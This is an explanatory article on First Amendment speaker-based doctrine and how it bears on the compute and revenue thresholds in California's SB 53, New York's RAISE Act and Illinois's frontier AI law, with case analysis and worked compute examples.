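# Speaker-based distinctions and compute or revenue thresholds in United States frontier AI laws

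## What is a speaker-based law, and why does it matter for AI rules?

A speaker-based law burdens or favours speech according to who is speaking. The term comes from court decisions on the First Amendment to the United States Constitution. The distinction matters for AI rules because state laws on the most capable models, known as frontier models, apply only to certain developers. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, require frontier developers to publish documents about how they assess and reduce risk. Such laws exempt most AI companies because they usually cover only developers whose models took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train (the compute threshold). Their fullest duties apply only to developers that also earn more than about $500 million a year (the revenue threshold).

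A company required to publish information can object that the state is forcing it to speak. If its smaller rivals are exempt, it can also object that the state is singling out certain speakers. Whether that objection succeeds depends on which legal test the court applies, and the tests differ so much in strictness that the choice often decides the case.

### Whom the First Amendment binds and protects

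The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Its text mentions only Congress, but the Fourteenth Amendment extends the rule to states and towns. The rule does not apply when one private party silences another (ACLU, *First Amendment 101*, 2026).

Companies, like people, have free speech rights. The Supreme Court treats a business that selects and arranges other people's material as a speaker, whether it runs a newspaper or a social media feed. This protection does not extend to foreign organisations operating abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a guide for members of Congress, notes that the Free Speech Clause applies to laws that compel a message as well as to laws that restrict one. This matters for AI because a government that makes a company publish information about its products is regulating that company's speech, as *First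 Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) points out.

### The order in which a court asks its questions

The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the usual steps for reviewing a free speech challenge in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier* (2025), a dispute over a Florida law that keeps young children off social media platforms with addictive features. A court first asks whether the law burdens speech. If it does, the court decides whether the law is content-based or content-neutral, which determines the test it then applies.

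Many laws that affect speech do not raise a First Amendment issue. The Supreme Court repeated an old example in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). A ban on outdoor fires may stop a protester from burning a flag, but it does not call for strict scrutiny because it has nothing to do with the protester's message. General economic rules usually get the same treatment, even when they cost a publisher money. But the Eleventh Circuit explained that a special rule that applies only to certain speakers does raise a First Amendment issue.

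The line between laws that regulate speech and laws that regulate something else is unclear. *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) concerned a federal law that would shut the video app out of the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Supreme Court acknowledged that it had no clear framework for laws that regulate something other than speech but fall hardest on speakers, and it assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. Calling speech something else does little to help a government avoid First Amendment review. Colorado described its ban on conversion therapy as a regulation of "treatment", but the Supreme Court said in *Chiles* that a counsellor who only talks is only speaking. By the same reasoning, a rule about how an AI company stores its model files would probably not count as a regulation of speech, while a rule requiring the company to publish a safety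 document would.

### Content-based, content-neutral and speaker-based

The ACLU uses a protest curfew to show the difference between kinds of law, and the example stretches easily to cover speakers:

- A city bans all protests after 11 p.m. This is content-neutral: the city can justify the rule without reference to what anyone says.
- A city bans protests about politics after 11 p.m. This is content-based, because the rule applies to speech on account of its topic. Had the city banned only protests in favour of one party, the rule would be viewpoint-based, the worst kind of content discrimination.
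- A city bans protests after 11 p.m. by any group with more than 1,000 members. This is speaker-based. (The ACLU's own table has no such entry.)

A law with neutral wording can also count as content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what the speech says, or passed it because it disagreed with the message. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), however, courts have looked at the wording first, and they apply strict scrutiny to a law that sorts speech by topic on its face, even if the government's motive was good.

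Courts go easier on neutral laws because they are less likely to remove particular ideas from public debate. The National Constitution Center's *The Meaning of Free Speech* gives limits on noise, blocking traffic and large signs as typical examples, which few people would call censorship.

### The four tests

Once a court has classified the law, it applies one of several tests. Four matter for AI rules.

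| Test | What it covers | What the law must satisfy | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based laws | Narrow tailoring to a compelling interest, with no less restrictive alternative | The law falls |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral laws | Advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech; does not burden substantially more speech than necessary | The law has a fair chance |
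| *Central Hudson* | Limits on lawful, non-misleading commercial speech | Directly advances a substantial interest; no more extensive than necessary | Mixed |
| *Zauderer* review | Compelled commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | Reasonably related to a sufficient government interest; not unjustified or unduly burdensome | Most laws survive |

Under strict scrutiny, the government carries the burden of proof, and it usually loses because the law doesn't fit its purpose closely enough. In *Reed*, for example, the town of Gilbert, Arizona, limited a church's directional signs to six square feet and a few hours of display but allowed ideological signs of up to 20 square feet with no time limit. The town said the rules protected its appearance and road safety. The Supreme Court found the code hopelessly underinclusive, meaning that it left out cases presenting the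 same problem, because a small sign pointing to a church service is no uglier than a large ideological sign and probably less distracting.

Some laws survive strict scrutiny. The Free Speech Center's *Illinois v. Trump (7th Circuit)* cites *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), in which the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's 100-foot campaign-free zone around polling places. Before the TikTok case reached the Supreme Court, the appeals court assumed that strict scrutiny applied and upheld the law on national security grounds. Not all justices have wanted the test to apply automatically. In *Reed*, Justice Breyer preferred to treat content discrimination as a rule of thumb. In *Chiles*, Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote that a law based on content but neutral as to viewpoint would have raised a harder question than Colorado's did.

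Intermediate scrutiny is easier for a government to satisfy, as *TikTok* shows. The challengers argued that China was unlikely to demand the app's user data, since it had better ways to get such information. The Supreme Court replied that Congress could act on a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, even if China had not yet done it. Congress also did not have to choose the least restrictive option or deal with every other app that gathers data. A state defending an AI law aimed at disasters that have not happened would want the same latitude, but it might not get all of it. The Court deferred to Congress partly because the case concerned national security and foreign policy, which are federal responsibilities. The Congressional Research Service describes even intermediate scrutiny as a high bar, and governments sometimes fail it because they cannot show that the harm is real.

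The two remaining tests take their names from cases about business speech. *Central Hudson* (1980) governs commercial speech, which is mainly speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. It requires a reasonable but not perfect fit between the law and its goal. Judge Jesus Bernal used this test in March 2026 in a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to a California law that makes developers post summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that the judge refused to block the law for the time being but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win later.

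A state defending a disclosure law would most like courts to apply the test from *Zauderer* (1985), because the government has to prove little under it. The main dispute is whether the test applies, since judges disagree about what makes a disclosure "uncontroversial" and about whether the test covers laws that aren't meant to prevent deception.

Lawyers also use the term "heightened scrutiny" for any review stricter than the minimal check that a law has some rational connection to a legitimate goal. The Supreme Court called for heightened scrutiny in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), which challengers of speaker-based laws rely on. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Court did not explain whether it meant strict scrutiny or a tougher version of intermediate scrutiny.

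### Why speaker-based laws have no test of their own

The table has no row for speaker-based laws. When a law treats some speakers differently from others, a court must still decide whether the law is content-based or content-neutral, and the difference in treatment is evidence on that question.

The curfew for groups with more than 1,000 members could restrict a message in one city and only manage crowds in another. If only one group in the city is that large, and it has spent the past year attacking the mayor, the curfew in effect restricts criticism of the mayor, though it never mentions criticism. If the city has 20 such groups from across the political spectrum, and the police cannot keep large crowds safe in the dark, the curfew is about crowds. The wording is the same in both cities, but only in the first does the choice of speakers stand in for a choice of messages.

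The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *TikTok*. It took from *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) the concern that governments often use a speaker's identity to control content. It took its rule from *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), under which strict scrutiny applies when a preference for certain speakers reflects a preference for what they say, but not when a "special characteristic" of the regulated speakers, unrelated to their message, justifies the difference.

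Congress named TikTok in the statute, making the law plainly speaker-based, but the Supreme Court still applied only intermediate scrutiny. TikTok's special characteristic was that a foreign adversary could use its control of the platform to collect data on 170 million Americans, and TikTok could not have escaped the law by changing the videos it showed. The Court also called its holding narrow and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own inquiry. *TikTok* therefore establishes that a speaker-based law can be content-neutral, but not that a particular AI threshold is.

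A content-based law does not avoid strict scrutiny by applying only to certain speakers. The lower court in *Reed* had thought that a rule based on who was speaking must be content-neutral. The Supreme Court disagreed, explaining that a law limiting what only newspapers may print would still get strict scrutiny. In *Chiles*, Colorado's ban applied only to licensed professionals, and the Supreme Court said that this "changes nothing".

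The speakers a law leaves out can matter again at the last stage, when the court applies the test. In the Florida case, the trade associations complained that Disney+ and Hulu had many of the same addictive features but were not covered. The Eleventh Circuit treated this as an argument about underinclusiveness, with no bearing on whether the law was neutral. It let Florida enforce the law during the appeal. Under intermediate scrutiny, the argument is usually weak because a government may address a problem in parts. Under strict scrutiny, it was enough to invalidate Gilbert's sign code. A gap that the government cannot explain may also lead a court to doubt the law's stated purpose. In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court contrasted the app with video games, which California had once singled out without a persuasive reason.

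### The dispute over AI thresholds

Critics of the AI thresholds argue that the law burdens a few speakers whom the legislature has identified by description. A statute does not have to name the companies if its compute and revenue thresholds together cover only a few. Those companies must then speak publicly on a subject the state chose, while smaller rivals may stay silent.

Defenders see the thresholds as ordinary size rules. They depend on computing operations or dollars, not on anyone's opinions, and a developer cannot avoid either threshold by changing what it says. For the compute threshold, defenders can add that scale is itself the special characteristic, because larger training runs tend to produce models that can do more damage. A court may want evidence for that factual claim. The revenue threshold needs a separate justification, since income does not measure how dangerous a model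 is. The most likely one is that richer companies can better afford to comply. No court appears to have ruled on such a threshold in a frontier AI law, so both positions are predictions based on cases about other industries.

Even if a state successfully defends its law's thresholds, the law could still face strict scrutiny because it requires speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that courts usually treat a law requiring a speaker to say something specific as content-based, unless the speech counts as commercial.

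## Which developers do the frontier AI laws cover?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, and all three use the same compute and revenue thresholds. A company that passes only the compute threshold is a "frontier developer" and has a few duties. One that passes both is a "large frontier developer" and has many more. A company that has never passed the compute threshold has no duties under these laws, regardless of its revenue or what its models can do.

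### The definitions

The definitions come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and New York and Illinois copied them with few changes. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model that learns from broad data and suits many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes the original training run and later rounds, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a model that it intends to take past the threshold.

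The revenue threshold counts the previous calendar year's gross revenue for the developer and its affiliates, meaning any person or company that controls it, that it controls, or that shares an owner with it. The statutes do not limit the count to revenue from AI or from customers in the state. A small AI lab inside a large retail group would be a large frontier developer if it passed the compute threshold. A start-up that had raised billions but sold little would not be one, because investment is not revenue, and an investor's own revenue counts only if the investor controls the start-up.

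| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Compute-cost threshold | None | None (the 2025 text had one, at $100 million) | None |
| Revenue threshold for the upper tier | More than $500 million in the preceding year | More than $500 million in the preceding year | More than $500 million in the preceding year |
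| Affiliates | Their revenue counts | Their revenue counts | Their revenue counts |
| Fine-tuning and other later training | Counts towards the compute total | Counts towards the compute total | Counts towards the compute total |
| Exemptions for research bodies | None | Accredited New York colleges and universities, for academic AI research; the Empire AI consortium | None |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

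According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws are a de facto national standard because companies release their models nationwide.

New York's exemptions are more plainly speaker-based than either threshold. If a New York university and a company trained identical models for research, only the company would have to publish anything. Empire AI, a state-backed partnership that gives researchers access to computing power, has the same exemption as the university. Illinois has no such exemption, but its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a "person" as an individual, a business or another nongovernmental organisation, which arguably leaves out state universities. New York's definition has the same limit.

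### Does New York still have a cost test?

Law firms' summaries of New York's RAISE Act differ because they describe different versions of it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill on December 19, 2025, after legislators had agreed to change it. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* summarises the text signed in December and warns that changes were coming.

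Hochul signed the changes on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill repealed the 2025 article and replaced it with the current text of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It also replaced the old definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes. The current definitions, in the New York Legislature's *Section 1420* (2026), contain no cost test. The old text is still online in places, including the legal database Counsel Stack, so readers will probably keep mistaking it for current law for a while.

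### Working out a model's training compute

Developers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. The factor of 6 covers roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, plus four more to work out how the parameter should change. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

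6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

This model is 20% over the threshold. If it were trained on 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. But if the developer then used another 5 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.01 × 10^26 and the model would become a frontier model.

A model's total number of parameters can overstate its training compute. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. A trillion-parameter model that used 50 billion parameters per token would need about 6 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 20 trillion tokens, or 6% of the threshold.

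The statutes are less clear about a company that downloads someone else's frontier model and trains it a little further. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, so such a company is probably not covered. Illinois's law refers more loosely to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which also suggests that the company is not covered, but less clearly.

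### What each tier must do

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The statutes define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

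The table sorts the main duties by what they require of a company, because the First Amendment objection is strongest against duties to speak publicly and weakest against duties to act.

| Duty | Who has it | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model | Every frontier developer | Public speech |
| Publish a safety framework, and justify any material change to it within 30 days | Large frontier developers | Public speech |
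| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to the transparency report | Large frontier developers | Public speech |
| Publish the outside auditor's report, with redactions, and a summary of it | Large frontier developers (Illinois only) | Public speech |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Report to the state |
| Send summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | Report to the state |
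| File a statement of ownership and contacts | Large frontier developers (New York and Illinois) | Report to the state |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Limit on speech |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | Every frontier developer (California and Illinois) | Conduct |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally | Large frontier developers (California and Illinois) | Conduct |
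| Carry out and comply with the company's own safety framework | Large frontier developers | Conduct |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large frontier developers (Illinois only) | Conduct |

The basic transparency report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages it supports, its types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but nothing about danger. A company can put all this in the model card it would probably publish anyway.

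Only developers in the upper tier, the large frontier developers, must make public statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. With each new model, the company must also summarise its risk assessments and their results. The revenue threshold therefore determines who must speak publicly about the subject most likely to provoke a constitutional objection. A smaller frontier developer, which meets only the compute threshold, has to produce only the basic report, but if it chooses to discuss catastrophic risk, it must not mislead people about it.

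The framework duty combines speech with conduct, because a large frontier developer must publish a description of its own practices and then follow them. None of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety for models. A state could defend the duty as a safety rule with a publication requirement attached. A company could answer that the state has no safety standard of its own and is mainly requiring speech. Illinois's audit requirement makes its law more of a conduct rule, since an outsider must check whether the company did what it promised. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that California and New York have no such requirement.

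Reports to the state are mostly confidential. California, New York and Illinois all exempt reports of critical safety incidents from their public-records laws. Developers have 15 days to file these reports in California and 72 hours in the other two states. The ownership statements are less private because New York and Illinois must publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed them.

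The revenue threshold also determines who can be fined, because the California, New York and Illinois laws penalize only large frontier developers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports, but these laws set no fine for failing to do so.

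Illinois requires large developers to have a framework from January 2028, but the duty to publish transparency reports has no separate start date and so presumably begins with the rest of the law in January 2027. A large developer's report must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework. In 2027, a developer could argue that Illinois does not yet require a framework. Most large developers will already have written one for California, so the argument may never come up.

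### Where the thresholds came from

California's first attempt was Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Besides requiring disclosure, the bill would have made developers build in a way to shut a model down and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe but said he would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

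SB 1047's cost and compute thresholds roughly coincided. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. If the price of computing halved, the same run would fall below a $100 million cost threshold but still be above the compute threshold. As chips get cheaper, a cost threshold therefore stops covering some developers unless someone lowers it.

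SB 53 at first had no financial test. In early July 2025, it covered any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. In its analysis for a July 16 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed adding an annual revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". A company below that threshold would have had no duties as a large developer, however powerful its model was.

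By September, the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. An analysis that month by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among changes meant "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. But they also created the lower tier, so that developers under the revenue threshold would have to publish something. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, supported the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

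Both sides in a lawsuit could use this history. It supports the state's claim of neutrality, since the committee based the revenue threshold on compliance burdens and showed no interest in what large companies say about AI. But it also suggests that the $500 million figure came from bargaining, since neither committee analysis explains why a developer earning $400 million needs less oversight than one earning $600 million. Challengers could also cite the findings of the California Legislature, which said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier but acknowledged that their models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might need another law.

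### Four invented companies

| Company | Training compute | Annual revenue | Status in all three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1.2 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Large frontier developer |
| Birch | 1.2 × 10^26 | $80 million | Frontier developer |
| Cedar | 6 × 10^25 | $40 billion | Not covered |
| Dogwood | 4.2 × 10^24 | $20 million | Not covered |

Alder and Birch each trained a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Suppose the two models are equally good at everything, including designing weapons. Alder must publish a framework and summarise its risk assessments. Birch must publish the basic report and tell the state about any critical safety incident, but it need not say whether its model could help someone make a weapon. If Alder bought control of Birch, their combined revenue would put Birch in the upper tier, even if its model stayed the same.

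Cedar is a large software company whose model has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. It could afford a compliance department more easily than Alder could. But Cedar has no duties, because it hasn't passed the compute threshold and the revenue threshold only applies to developers that have.

Dogwood is the hardest case for the state to explain. It made its model by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one's answers. The model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens, and in this example it matches Alder's. The statutes count the computing power used for the original training run and any later training of the same model. They do not mention the computing power that went into the larger model, so Dogwood is probably well below the threshold. Under New York's 2025 text, a distilled model could count as a frontier model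 if it cost more than $5 million in computing. Dogwood might still have escaped the main duties, because that text had a separate test for large developers. The 2026 amendment removed the distillation rule.

A challenger would use Dogwood to argue that the laws are underinclusive. How common such companies are depends on whether compute tracks risk.

### How many companies are covered?

No official count of covered developers exists yet. The first should come from the lists of large frontier developers that New York and Illinois must publish once companies start filing statements in 2027. Projections have mostly counted models. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* cites an analysis that projected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The number of companies is much lower because one company can train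 many models.

A rough estimate for the upper tier is between five and ten. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the most likely members, since they train some of the largest models and comfortably pass $500 million a year when their affiliates' revenue counts. Microsoft, Amazon and a few Chinese companies may belong there too. (The statutes do not exempt foreign developers, although a foreign company operating abroad could not raise a First Amendment objection.)

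The lower tier probably has only a few members and may have none. A company in it must be able to pay for a training run that costs something like $100 million while having annual revenue of no more than $500 million, so at most a handful of well-funded start-ups qualify. This tier should grow as computing gets cheaper and more small companies can afford to pass 10^26 operations. For now, the laws' heaviest speech duties fall on a small group of companies.

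### Federal proposals and the power to change the thresholds

Congress could replace or suspend the state thresholds. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would require "large developers" to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws that target AI model development. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) followed in July. According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), it could become the first comprehensive federal law on frontier AI.

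The compute threshold became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026, when a draft bill by Anthropic leaked. The draft would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that this would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). AI safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft, so the threshold may also change.

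The European Union already uses a compute threshold of 10^25 operations (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). That threshold would cover Cedar, the rich software company in the example above, but still not Dogwood.

A federal threshold could also affect California's. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and align its recommendations with any federal definition that fits the purposes of SB 53. The review must consider whether a company can tell before training whether the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those criteria favour simple numerical thresholds over tests of what a model can do. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department invited public comments until June 1, 2026. The first report is due by January 1, 2027.

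The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass them. Earlier proposals would have given officials more power. Drafts on LegiPlex show that SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition by regulation every year. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer", but legislators removed that power before the bill passed.

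New York and Illinois have weaker review duties. Their agencies must publish yearly reports, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, that include any recommended updates to the law, but neither agency has to examine the thresholds specifically. New York's regulator has a broader power to consider additional reporting or publication requirements by regulation, so it could make large frontier developers disclose more publicly without any change to the thresholds.

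## What do Sorrell and Citizens United forbid?

A developer that exceeds both thresholds and wants to challenge its publication duties would probably first cite two Supreme Court opinions by Justice Anthony Kennedy. *Sorrell* struck down a Vermont law on drug marketing, and *Citizens United* struck down a federal ban on election spending by corporations. Both opinions criticise laws that single out speakers, in language broad enough to cover an AI threshold, but their holdings are narrower than that language.

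### Vermont's rules on prescription records

A pharmacy that fills a prescription learns which doctor prescribed which drug. Many pharmacies sell this information to data companies, which write reports on doctors' prescribing habits and lease them to drug manufacturers. The manufacturers' sales representatives, known as detailers, use the reports to choose which doctors to visit and what to say. The visits are expensive, so manufacturers mostly use them to promote brand-name drugs still under patent.

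In *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), the Supreme Court reviewed a 2007 Vermont law restricting the use of records that showed which drugs each doctor prescribed. Without the doctor's consent, pharmacies and insurers could not sell these records or let anyone use them to market drugs, and drug manufacturers could not use them for marketing. The law had exceptions for healthcare research, law enforcement, educating patients about treatments, and checking that doctors followed an insurer's list of preferred drugs.

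Suppose a doctor in Burlington usually prescribes an old, cheap blood-pressure drug. Under Vermont's law, a university researcher could buy records of this, and an insurer could use them to check the doctor's compliance with its list of covered drugs. But a drug company's detailer could not use them to persuade the doctor to switch to a new brand. The Court thought Vermont could even give the records to academics who wanted to argue for generic drugs.

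The Court said Vermont's law burdened "disfavored speech by disfavored speakers". The law was content-based because it disfavoured marketing, which is speech with a particular content, and speaker-based because it disfavoured drug manufacturers, while many other speakers could use the same records.

The Vermont legislature's formal findings weakened the state's case. The legislature wrote that the goals of marketing programmes "are often in conflict with the goals of the state", and that debate about medicines was one-sided because brand-name companies could pay for expensive campaigns. The same act funded a programme to teach doctors about cheaper drugs. The Court had already classified the law from its wording, but the findings led it to the more serious conclusion that Vermont was in practice discriminating against a viewpoint. The state could not hinder the other side's speech, though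 it remained free to argue for generic drugs itself.

Vermont's law might have been unconstitutional even if its wording had been neutral. The Court gave the example of a government that tries to stop a demonstration by requiring two years' notice for every parade permit. That law would not single out any topic or speaker, but its purpose would still make it unconstitutional. A challenger could cite this example against an AI law if there were evidence that legislators chose a threshold to punish certain companies for their opinions.

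Vermont also argued that it was regulating a product, not speech. A federal appeals court had accepted a similar argument when it upheld laws in Maine and New Hampshire, comparing prescription data to beef jerky. Another appeals court struck down Vermont's law, which the Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc.* (2011) describes as functionally identical to those laws. The Supreme Court saw a strong argument that the data was speech but did not decide the question. It reasoned that even if the data was only a commodity, Vermont was denying it to certain speakers because of what they would say, like a state banning trade magazines from buying ink.

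### Which test did Vermont fail?

In *Sorrell*, the Court said that "heightened" scrutiny applied, but that the result would be the same under the commercial-speech test or a stricter one. It then applied the commercial-speech test, which was essentially *Central Hudson*, a form of intermediate scrutiny.

*Sorrell* therefore holds that Vermont's law, which burdened marketing by certain speakers, failed intermediate review. The Court did not require strict scrutiny for that law, let alone for every speaker-based law. The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for business interests, filed a brief on the winning side. Even so, its chief counsel wrote in "*Sorrell v. IMS Health*," an article in the *Cato Supreme Court Review*, that the decision's meaning for later cases was far from clear.

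Vermont offered three main justifications, and the Court rejected each of them:

- **Privacy.** Doctors may want to keep their prescribing habits confidential, but pharmacies could share the records with almost anyone for any purpose except marketing. The Court said that a law allowing disclosure only in a few narrow circumstances would have been a different case.
- **Harassment.** Some doctors said that detailers pressured them. The Court answered that doctors can refuse to meet detailers, and many do.
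- **Health and cost.** Vermont hoped that doctors would prescribe cheaper and safer drugs. But the law could achieve this only by making detailers less persuasive, and the Court said that a state may not restrict truthful speech because it persuades people.

Sorrell also leaves states some room to choose whom to regulate according to risk. The Court repeated that a state may regulate price advertising in one industry but not others if the risk of fraud is greater in that industry. Vermont lost because it had no neutral reason for its choice. It did not even claim that detailing was false or misleading. A state defending an AI threshold would argue that it has a neutral reason, because models trained with more compute can do more damage.

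### Justice Breyer and ordinary regulation

Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Kagan. He saw Vermont's law as ordinary economic regulation because it did not forbid or require anyone to say anything, and it limited the use of information that existed only because the state regulated pharmacies. He would have given the legislature considerable deference and asked whether the law's harm to speech was out of proportion to its benefits. He also thought the law passed the usual test for commercial speech.

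Breyer objected mainly that regulators routinely draw lines by topic and by speaker. Electricity regulators oversee what companies say about electricity, and the Food and Drug Administration controls what drug companies say about drugs but not what furniture makers say about furniture. A drug company may not promote an unapproved use, while an independent researcher may advise a doctor against that use. If such lines triggered heightened scrutiny, judges would have to review a large part of business regulation. Breyer feared a return to the era of *Lochner v. New York* (1905), when the Court struck down economic laws it thought unwise.

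Two of Breyer's examples resemble the AI laws. An energy regulator might require manufacturers of home appliances to publicise ways to save energy but exempt producers of industrial equipment, so that only part of the industry has a duty to publish information. Breyer also mentioned the Sherman Act, an antitrust law that singles out monopolists for their market power and limits some of their truthful speech.

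The majority suggested that a government might defend many of these rules as ways to prevent false or misleading speech, and it did not say that they were invalid. That defence would suit the AI laws' ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It fits the duty to publish a safety framework less well, because a company that has made no statements has not misled anyone. The majority was also not persuaded by the comparison with *Lochner*. Kennedy accepted that the Constitution does not enact an economic theory but replied that it does enact the First Amendment.

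The justices also disagreed about the facts. Breyer found no evidence that anyone in Vermont used prescription records to promote generic drugs, or that the records circulated widely. Other state rules already required pharmacists to keep them confidential. If he was right, the favoured speakers in *Sorrell* were mostly hypothetical. The majority relied on what the statute allowed, so a challenger to an AI law might not have to identify a real company that the law favours, like Birch, the low-revenue developer in the earlier example.

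### The ban on corporate election spending

The law in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) restricted speech more directly. It barred corporations and unions from spending their general funds on messages that expressly urged people to vote for or against a candidate. It also barred them from paying for broadcasts that named a candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. A violation was a felony.

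Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation with an annual budget of about $12 million, made a 90-minute film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on cable television during the 2008 presidential primaries. The law would have let it pay for this through a political action committee, a separate fund with its own donors and reporting rules. The Court did not accept this as a substitute, because such a fund is legally a different speaker and is expensive to run. Fewer than 2,000 of the country's millions of corporations had one.

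The Court struck down the ban by five votes to four. It applied strict scrutiny because the law burdened political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. The Court also said that the First Amendment prohibits restrictions that distinguish among speakers, "allowing speech by some but not others", and that such restrictions are "all too often simply a means to control content".

The Court also said that a government may commit a constitutional wrong by picking out preferred speakers, even if it has no wish to control content, because it takes from the others the chance to win respect for their voices. The Court acknowledged that it had upheld some restrictions on groups such as students, prisoners, soldiers and civil servants. It explained that government institutions such as schools and the army cannot operate without some control over what people in them say, whereas elections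 can.

The government originally justified the ban by pointing to corporate wealth. In *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), the Court had let Michigan restrict corporate election spending because large corporate fortunes might distort elections. *Citizens United* overruled *Austin* and stated the rule that a government may not limit political speech because of the speaker's wealth. The Court reasoned that all speakers use money from the economy to pay for their speech, and that newspaper companies also have large fortunes.

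The ban was also a poor way to control wealth. About 5.8 million for-profit corporations filed tax returns in 2006, and most were small. More than 75% of corporations that paid corporate income tax took in less than $1 million a year. The ban covered an incorporated family shop but not a billionaire spending personal money. The Court remarked that the law was "not even aimed at amassed wealth", so the Court never had to decide whether a law could apply only to corporations above a certain revenue.

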